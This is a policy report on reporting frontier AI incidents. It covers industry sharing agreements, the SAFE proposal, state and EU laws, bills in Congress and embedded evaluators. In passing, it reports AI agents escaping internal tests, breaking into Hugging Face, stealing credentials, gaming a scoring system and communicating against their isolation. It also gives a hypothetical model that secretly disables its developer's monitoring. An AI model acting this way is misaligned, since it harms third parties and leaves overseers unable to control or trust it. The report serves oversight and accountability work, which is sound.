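Developers take much less legal risk by warning one another about a dangerous model than by pausing together. Six large companies have already agreed to share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023. After the Hugging Face breach, a much broader group of technology companies proposed another exchange, called SAFE. Both exchanges are private, so neither can protect a company from regulators or from people its models have harmed.

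### What the Forum's members share

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the member firms signed what Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as a voluntary arrangement between companies. A brief from May 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), lists what they may share:

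- weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards;
- threats from people trying to break into models or tamper with them;
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

The last category is closest to the advice a safe harbour would offer. A company whose unreleased model could break into well-defended networks could already tell the other five members before the model had harmed anyone.

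Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as testing their own models for the same problem, improving their safeguards or preparing for an incident. Using a rival's warning to build a more capable model would break the agreement, but a breach would be hard to prove because a developer cannot forget what it has learned, such as which training method gave a rival's model its hacking skills.

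The Forum reports that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not explained in these accounts whether a company can share a warning without the other members knowing its source, which they could often guess because the Forum has only six members.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for biology and hacking prompts that could serve good or harmful purposes. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements in safety, but does not say how many warnings members shared or give an example of one that led a company to delay a model. The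 report is reasonable evidence that rivals will share technical information about attacks on their models, but it provides little evidence about whether they would admit to a serious failure of their own.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both members in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Membership gave the two companies a confidential channel for warnings, but the agreement did not require OpenAI to use it.

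### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prepare for future risks. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

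In the Hugging Face case, telling other developers how the agents had escaped would have been information sharing. Notifying a regulator would have been incident reporting. Shutting down the agents and replacing the stolen credentials was incident response.

The Frontier Model Forum expects that companies would share fewer findings with other developers if doing so automatically triggered a duty to report them to a regulator. It therefore wants companies to share near misses mainly through voluntary channels, and wants compulsory reporting to cover only clearly defined incidents. It also warns that reports can be unreliable if a short deadline requires companies to give the cause of an incident before they have found it.

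These are sensible concerns, and aviation has a similar division between voluntary reports of mistakes and compulsory reports of accidents. But the Forum's members would have to comply with any reporting law, so they benefit from a narrow one. If near misses stayed within the Forum, regulators might never hear about them. American nuclear operators dealt with this by having INPO tell the regulator about serious problems at particular plants. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments, and plans to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members.

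### SAFE's rules and deadlines

The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The chip maker Nvidia announced the alliance, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, now runs it. On 4 August the foundation published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

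Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* listed cases in which an AI system:

- enters or exploits another organisation's systems without permission;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report some near misses. They would have to preserve detailed evidence, including the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the credentials it held. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies, warn those affected and recommend fixes.

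Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report a break-in even if it had believed the target was a simulation. The rule would cover the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. SAFE doesn't need the FAA's test of whether a violation was accidental, because it offers no leniency.

The draft sets these deadlines, according to Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*:

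| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data may have been exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, which would have met the most urgent deadline. Anthropic was slower to report the false murder tip, telling the Philadelphia police nine days after discovering it.

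OpenAI was slower still in Australia. In June 2026 one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that the company should have been much faster.

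Lehane supported international reporting standards in October but did not commit OpenAI to a deadline. He said the company contacts an affected organisation once it is confident an incident has occurred. He added that some governments want to know at once, while others want a thorough analysis first. SAFE's deadlines would largely settle that disagreement, because victims would get an early warning and the analysis would follow.

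The deadlines would not have helped between June and August, when OpenAI did not know about the breach. The draft also makes publication within 30 days "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company facing a lawsuit could use that wording to delay its public report for a long time.

SAFE may be most useful for near misses. An agent that tries and fails to cross a boundary attracts no publicity, but other companies running similar agents would want to know about it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that existing systems for reporting software flaws do not suit AI agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent misbehaves.

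SAFE might not cover a model that has a dangerous ability but hasn't tried to use it, because the events listed in the draft are things that an AI system has done. The Forum's agreement does cover such a model, but leaves each company to decide whether to share information about it.

### Reporting without immunity

Axios noted that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that report. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish argues that this could deter companies from being candid. The detailed records that help SAFE understand an incident could also help someone sue over it. A full set of SAFE evidence would reveal far more than the METR report on OpenAI's agents did.

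The drafters could not fix this by rewriting the proposal, because its terms would bind only SAFE's members.

The alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But a company that shares information about an attack is usually the victim. Under SAFE, an AI developer would often be reporting damage its own model had done to somebody else, which is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

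The developers with the most to report have also stayed out. On 9 October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were not members of the alliance. Of the Forum's six companies, only Amazon and Microsoft had joined. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they did not oppose all of its aims.

When asked whether the alliance was merely symbolic, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, pointed to its more than 100 members and said the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more. He also acknowledged that companies would ask whether sharing was good for them. A large membership would help SAFE learn how agents fail in banks, shops and software companies, but it would not make up for the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic.

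SAFE appears to be a draft. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, was still inviting comments on it. Companies therefore have a detailed proposal to discuss, but no record of how well it works.

### Who should receive the reports

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official who compared SAFE with NASA's aviation reporting system, thinks the draft leaves out the most important part of that system, which is a public, non-commercial body like NASA to receive the reports. SAFE would depend on the participating organisations, and governments would be only "non-controlling observers". Accascina points out in CircleID that the draft gives international public institutions no role.

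Accascina objects because whoever runs the exchange will influence what counts as an incident and which lessons reach the public. He compares this with the internet's system of names and addresses, which the United States began moving towards private-sector management in 1998. In his view, the new arrangement took until 2016 to gain the international legitimacy it should have had from the start.

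Accascina wants public institutions to help SAFE define incidents and spread the lessons, including to countries with few members, but he does not want governments to take it over or read its confidential reports. He would also let the company involved correct errors in a public report, but not decide by itself whether publication is safe.

The drafters respond that SAFE would be neutral. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance by people from across the AI field, with no single company or part of the industry in control. The same rules would apply to open models, which anyone can download, and to models that companies keep on their own servers. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* adds that defenders have to respond as fast as AI agents can attack. Accascina agrees that industry builds faster than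 governments, and notes that the draft appeared only a week after the alliance formed.

Neutrality between companies would stop Nvidia, for instance, from using SAFE against a competitor, but the members could still agree not to publish a finding that embarrassed them all. Accascina's proposal to include public institutions deals with that problem better than a promise of neutrality does.

A public agency, though, could face freedom of information requests for its files, as the NRC did for INPO's reports. A private exchange could shield its files from such requests, but a court could still order it to disclose them.

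The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that writes voluntary technical standards, plans to set up a group for exchanging lessons about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans voluntary principles for cases where capable AI agents exceed their tasks during training or testing.

A House bill introduced in November, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a public board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not punish anyone, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It would provide some of the public independence that Accascina finds missing, but its focus on major incidents would leave most near misses to voluntary exchanges.

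### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already given companies legal protection for sharing a narrower kind of information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details of an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which are ways of detecting or stopping one. Companies can share this information with the federal government or with one another.

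The law requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against companies for sharing or receiving this information in accordance with its rules (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Protection from liability*, 2024). It also protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange the information or help one another deal with cyber threats. In return, companies must remove personal details not directly related to the threat before sharing the information. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, state open-records laws do not apply to information that companies share voluntarily.

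State and local governments generally cannot use a shared indicator to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, according to the text published by GovInfo, though they can use it when writing rules to prevent cyber threats.

Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test through an unknown software flaw and break into another company. The developer could send its rivals details of the flaw and how the agents exploited it. If it followed the law's rules, nobody could successfully sue it for sending the warning, but the attacked company could still sue over the break-in. A safe harbour for AI should aim for something close to this, because it reduces the risk of sharing a warning without excusing the harm.

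It is less clear how much other information about AI the law would protect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he wanted Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A finding that a model deceives its testers, or could help someone make a biological weapon, would be hard to describe as a cyber threat indicator. The law's antitrust protection covers information and assistance, so it would be a weak defence for an agreement to pause.

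The law's future has been uncertain for more than a year. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and Congress has renewed it through short extensions attached to government funding bills. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

Most of the disagreement over renewing the law is about speech on social media. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry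 Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's version of the defence bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed.

The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that in early December negotiators were discussing a funding bill that would last until late March. Such a bill could bring another short extension, but the talks were still under way.

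Daniel had not seen much change in how companies share information since the original law expired, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That would be a bigger problem for an AI safe harbour, where every participant would be new. A developer might share a routine software flaw under a law that expires in a few days, but it would probably want more lasting protection before revealing that its most advanced model was dangerous.

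### A standards body for frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American brokers. By September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN, as cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

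Such a body, like the common auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, could discover a danger that a developer had missed or chosen not to mention. Testing before release would still have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them internally.

FINRA also has powers that a voluntary body would lack. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises its work. An AI body without similar backing could test a model and warn that it was dangerous, but could not stop the developer from releasing it.

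Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wanted agreed ways of measuring danger, channels for reporting failed tests outside the company, and a duty to fix the problems. Rubio-Licht doubted that the Trump administration would help, because it did not accept that AI poses the risks the industry was warning about.

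Giving the body real power would make it more useful, but it would also increase the harm from industry capture, in which an organisation serves the companies it is supposed to oversee. If the largest developers wrote the tests, they could make them easy for their own models to pass, or too expensive for smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez's objection to the proposed slowdown also applies here.

Elon Musk suggested in September that leading American and Chinese developers should test one another's models before release. Rivals would have a strong motive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them, and they would get an early look at a competitor's model.

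Independent testers under a government supervisor would avoid those conflicts, but only if the supervisor was willing to overrule the industry. It might not be, since the SEC oversaw the investment banks' voluntary programme and the programme still failed.

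## Reporting to governments: state laws, the EU and proposals for protected disclosure

A government, unlike a private exchange, can compel a developer to report and can promise that nobody will use the report against the developer. Laws in California and the European Union already require reports, and New York's will from January 2027. These laws offer developers little protection in return, and none requires a prompt warning about a dangerous unreleased model that has not yet harmed anyone.

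### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), if death or injury results;
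- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

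The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack, but nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The best argument for reporting it would rely on the deception clause, since the agents tried to fool OpenAI's scoring system and communicated with each other when OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

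A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

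The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. State officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government, after weighing risks such as the loss of trade secrets. From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary without names. The exemption from records requests is not a legal privilege, and SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies, so an injured party could still seek the report in court.

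Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are normally due every three months, although a developer can choose another reasonable schedule. The office can therefore learn of a danger before anyone is harmed, but possibly months after the developer found it.

### New York's RAISE Act

The final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's definition of an incident but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough information to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation. The first report need only give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved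 internal use. The developer can add the cause later, which largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about short deadlines.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, less than legislators originally proposed.

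Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay for that office. It must consider forwarding the reports to the state attorney general, who can sue developers that break the law. In aviation, by contrast, NASA keeps most voluntary reports away from the people who can punish pilots.

Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, but the exemption for the quarterly summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to summaries under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. Legislators presumably meant to exempt the summaries, but a developer might want that confirmed before writing a frank one.

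### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

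Article 3 defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

One death is enough to meet the definition, even if the developer never lost control of the model. Wei and Heim find the definition somewhat ambiguous. For example, the word "indirectly" leaves it unclear how far a developer must trace harm from a product that another company built on its model.

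A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 gives more precise deadlines. Developers that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. Officials must protect the trade secrets they receive.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers must report** | Four kinds of incident, mostly involving actual harm | The same four | Incidents leading to serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights law |
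| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Who may see them** | State and federal officials and legislators | The office and other government bodies | EU and national officials, under confidentiality rules |
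| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Near misses** | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Not covered |
| **Unreleased models** | Covered, but dangers without an incident appear only in summaries of internal use | Same as California | Mostly exempt during research and testing |

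A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### A dangerous model that has harmed no one

Suppose that on 2 February 2027 company A discovers that Kestrel, the fictional model from the earlier example about pausing, can break into well-defended networks. The company has not released Kestrel, which has attacked only test networks.

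In California, A would not have to file an incident report, because nobody has stolen Kestrel's weights, A still controls the model, and it has neither hurt anyone nor deceived its developer. If A already uses Kestrel for its own work and has assessed the catastrophic risk, it should include the finding in its next quarterly summary. But if A sent the last summary on 1 February, the next might not be due until May. A might also argue that testing a model is not "internal use". It would then have nothing to report until it released Kestrel and had to publish a summary of its risk assessments.

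New York would reach the same result, because its 72-hour deadline applies only once there has been an incident.

In the EU, A would probably have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Kestrel had passed, or would pass, the computing threshold. The notice would not have to mention Kestrel's hacking skills. The Act exempts most testing before release, and in any case no serious incident has occurred.

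But if Kestrel secretly disabled A's monitoring during ordinary work, and this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, A would have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, even though nobody was hurt. A would still have no serious incident to report in the EU.

### Compulsory and voluntary reporting

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems by seven design choices. Applied to SB 53, they show how little of the law is about learning from hazards:

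| Design choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others; a government or private body | Developers and the public, to a state agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
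| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for developers |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Official review and sharing, with an annual summary |

The fifth choice, whether to make reporting compulsory, matters most for a safe harbour. Compulsory reporting covers companies that would otherwise stay silent, including those with the most serious problems. It also spares a cautious developer from being the only one to admit a problem. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly by deterring careless security.

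But companies can exploit a badly drafted reporting duty. Some states excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The words "materially increased catastrophic risk" in SB 53 could give AI developers similar room to avoid reporting.

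The best argument for voluntary reporting is that most useful warnings come from events too minor for the law to require a report. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that covers only serious harm will miss most of the chances to learn, but requiring reports of everything could leave officials with more reports than they can handle.

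People may also be more candid when they are protected. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured only what they expected to do, but the result fits aviation's experience. Fear of litigation can also lead companies to keep fewer records, so compulsory reporting without protection might leave investigators with less evidence.

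Many industries combine the two, as aviation does. Wei and Heim suggest that voluntary channels can fill the gaps that compulsory reporting leaves.

For AI, this would mean compulsory reports of serious harm and a protected voluntary channel for most near misses. Kestrel is harder to classify because it has caused no harm, but the danger is too great to let A alone decide whether to report it. It would be better to require A to report the capability and to limit how others could use the report.

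Overlapping systems could make reporting harder. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but in New York the developer must still send the state a copy of each report.

### Kolt and colleagues' scheme

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) designed a system in which developers would report near misses and dangerous capabilities as well as harm. They expected concerns about liability, secrecy, reputation and competition to discourage developers from reporting. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so they knew something about how a developer would see these problems.

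To limit the loss of secrets, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each recipient different information. A would tell the government how it trained Kestrel, but would tell competitors and independent experts only what the model can do and how A is containing it. They acknowledge that deciding what to withhold is hard, because a technique for making a model safer may also be commercially valuable.

To protect A's reputation, the version for competitors and experts could leave out its name, although the government would still know it.

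Only developers that contribute information would receive any. This gives them a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. But a developer outside the system might be training a model with the same dangerous ability as Kestrel and would not get the warning. Warnings about urgent dangers should probably go to developers outside the system too.

Developers could also commit themselves with something like a refundable bond. They would pay before joining and get the money back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. For example, a developer might deposit $100 million and receive $20 million back each year for five years. If it left after two refunds, it would lose the remaining $60 million.

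The bond would discourage A from leaving, but it might not make A honest. If A hid its worst finding, it would keep receiving refunds unless somebody noticed. The deposit would also have to be very large to influence a company that could lose billions of dollars by delaying a model.

These measures could all be voluntary, but the liability safe harbour would require regulation. It would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system, and could follow existing safe harbours in environmental and financial regulation. Companies that misreported deliberately or through negligence could face penalties.

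Kolt and colleagues do not draft the rule, so it is unclear whether the rule would protect only A's report or also excuse harm that Kestrel later caused.

### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get reports of dangerous AI capabilities to people who can reduce the danger. It focuses on capabilities that pose a serious risk to public safety but may also help defenders, such as the ability to find flaws in software.

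Their scheme has three roles. A finder, such as a developer or an outside researcher, reports the capability. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, collects reports and passes on the important ones. Defenders, which include government agencies and private companies, then assess the danger and prepare for it before the public learns about it. The idea comes from how security researchers disclose software flaws.

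In the Kestrel example, A is the finder. The coordinator might alert a cybersecurity agency, which could work with A and use Kestrel to search for flaws in the software that power stations and hospitals rely on. The software's makers could then fix those flaws before A released the model. Anthropic arranged something similar itself when it gave a few vetted organisations access to Mythos.

The scheme would work less well for a model that deceives its developer, because no agency is clearly responsible for that danger and there may be nothing for outsiders to repair. O'Brien and colleagues call this a defence gap.

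They also found wide agreement among the experts they interviewed that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies might report too much to avoid liability for staying silent, or too little if they feared that a safe harbour would not cover their report. The law therefore needs to define clearly both which reports are required and which are protected.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted both voluntary and compulsory reporting to the coordinator. They hoped to improve on a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new requirement would probably need legislation.

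### Bills in Congress

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The House referred the bill to committee the same day, according to LegiScan.

The bill would require developers to report incidents to a new Commerce Department official within 72 hours. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Unlike California's law, the bill would not require a theft of weights or a loss of control to cause death or injury to count as an incident. The Hugging Face breach would therefore have been much easier to classify as one. Kestrel's hacking ability would still not count as an incident, although large developers would have to send quarterly summaries like those in California.

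Reports would be confidential, but state attorneys general could request them and sue developers that broke the reporting rules. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The part of the bill that creates these duties gives developers no immunity for what they report. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over harms they assess and exempt their assessment reports from freedom of information requests.

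OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support for audits is therefore not evidence that it would accept compulsory incident reports without immunity.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

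That power could discourage voluntary warnings, since A might have to stop work on Kestrel while B continued training a similar model.

The sponsors also want to replace state rules on frontier AI, including those on incident reporting, and name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A single federal system would be simpler for developers, but it would prevent states from adding protections or duties that Congress left out.

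Another House bill, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would create a voluntary programme and national database for AI flaws at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to House Science Committee Republicans.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect the developer much more strongly. The House referred the bill to committee on 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would require developers to tell the commerce secretary about dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, within seven days. If the secretary had designated Kestrel as a covered model, A would have to report Kestrel's hacking ability even though the model had never attacked a real network.

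The bill also covers near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious incidents. A developer would not have to report a near miss if its own safeguards prevented the harm. This limits the number of reports, but the government might not learn of a case in which the last of several safeguards barely worked.

In return for reporting, A would get a privilege. Nobody could obtain the report for a lawsuit against A or use it as evidence, and governments could not use the information in it to regulate or punish A. The same protection in court would cover documents that A created solely to prepare the report, but not Kestrel's original test results, which A created for another purpose. Anyone harmed by Kestrel could still sue using evidence obtained independently of the report.

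Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, officials could use a report to prevent or respond to a danger, and to enforce the duty to report. Violating that duty could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day. The Act combines compulsory reporting with much of the protection that usually comes with voluntary systems.

The ban on using reports to regulate may go too far. If several developers reported that their models could hack into hospitals, the government could respond to the immediate danger but might be unable to rely on those reports when writing lasting rules for those companies. The 2015 cybersecurity law is more flexible on this point.

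Reports might also not stay confidential, because the commerce secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving one about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If one of them leaked A's report, it would still be inadmissible against A in an American court, but A's customers and investors could react to it. The bill neither requires anyone to warn B nor gives B a reason to stop.

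## Outside evaluators and staff who raise concerns

A duty to report does little if a company's managers have not noticed the danger or would rather not know. Outside evaluators working inside the company might notice it, and employees might bypass their managers to report it. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators new access to their work. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their contact with outside safety organisations.

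### Examiners inside banks

Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan to slow AI development. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products.

Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has admitted the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them or send them away. Their agency can also order the bank to change. US law lets a bank show examiners privileged legal documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, but a developer has no such assurance when it shows documents to a private evaluator.

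Even examiners with these powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

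Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic gives newer evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

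These terms followed difficult negotiations. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

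Altman had matched Amodei's promise of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

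| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them** | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Access** | Broad, backed by law | Most internal systems, with listed exceptions | Selected models, data, records and staff |
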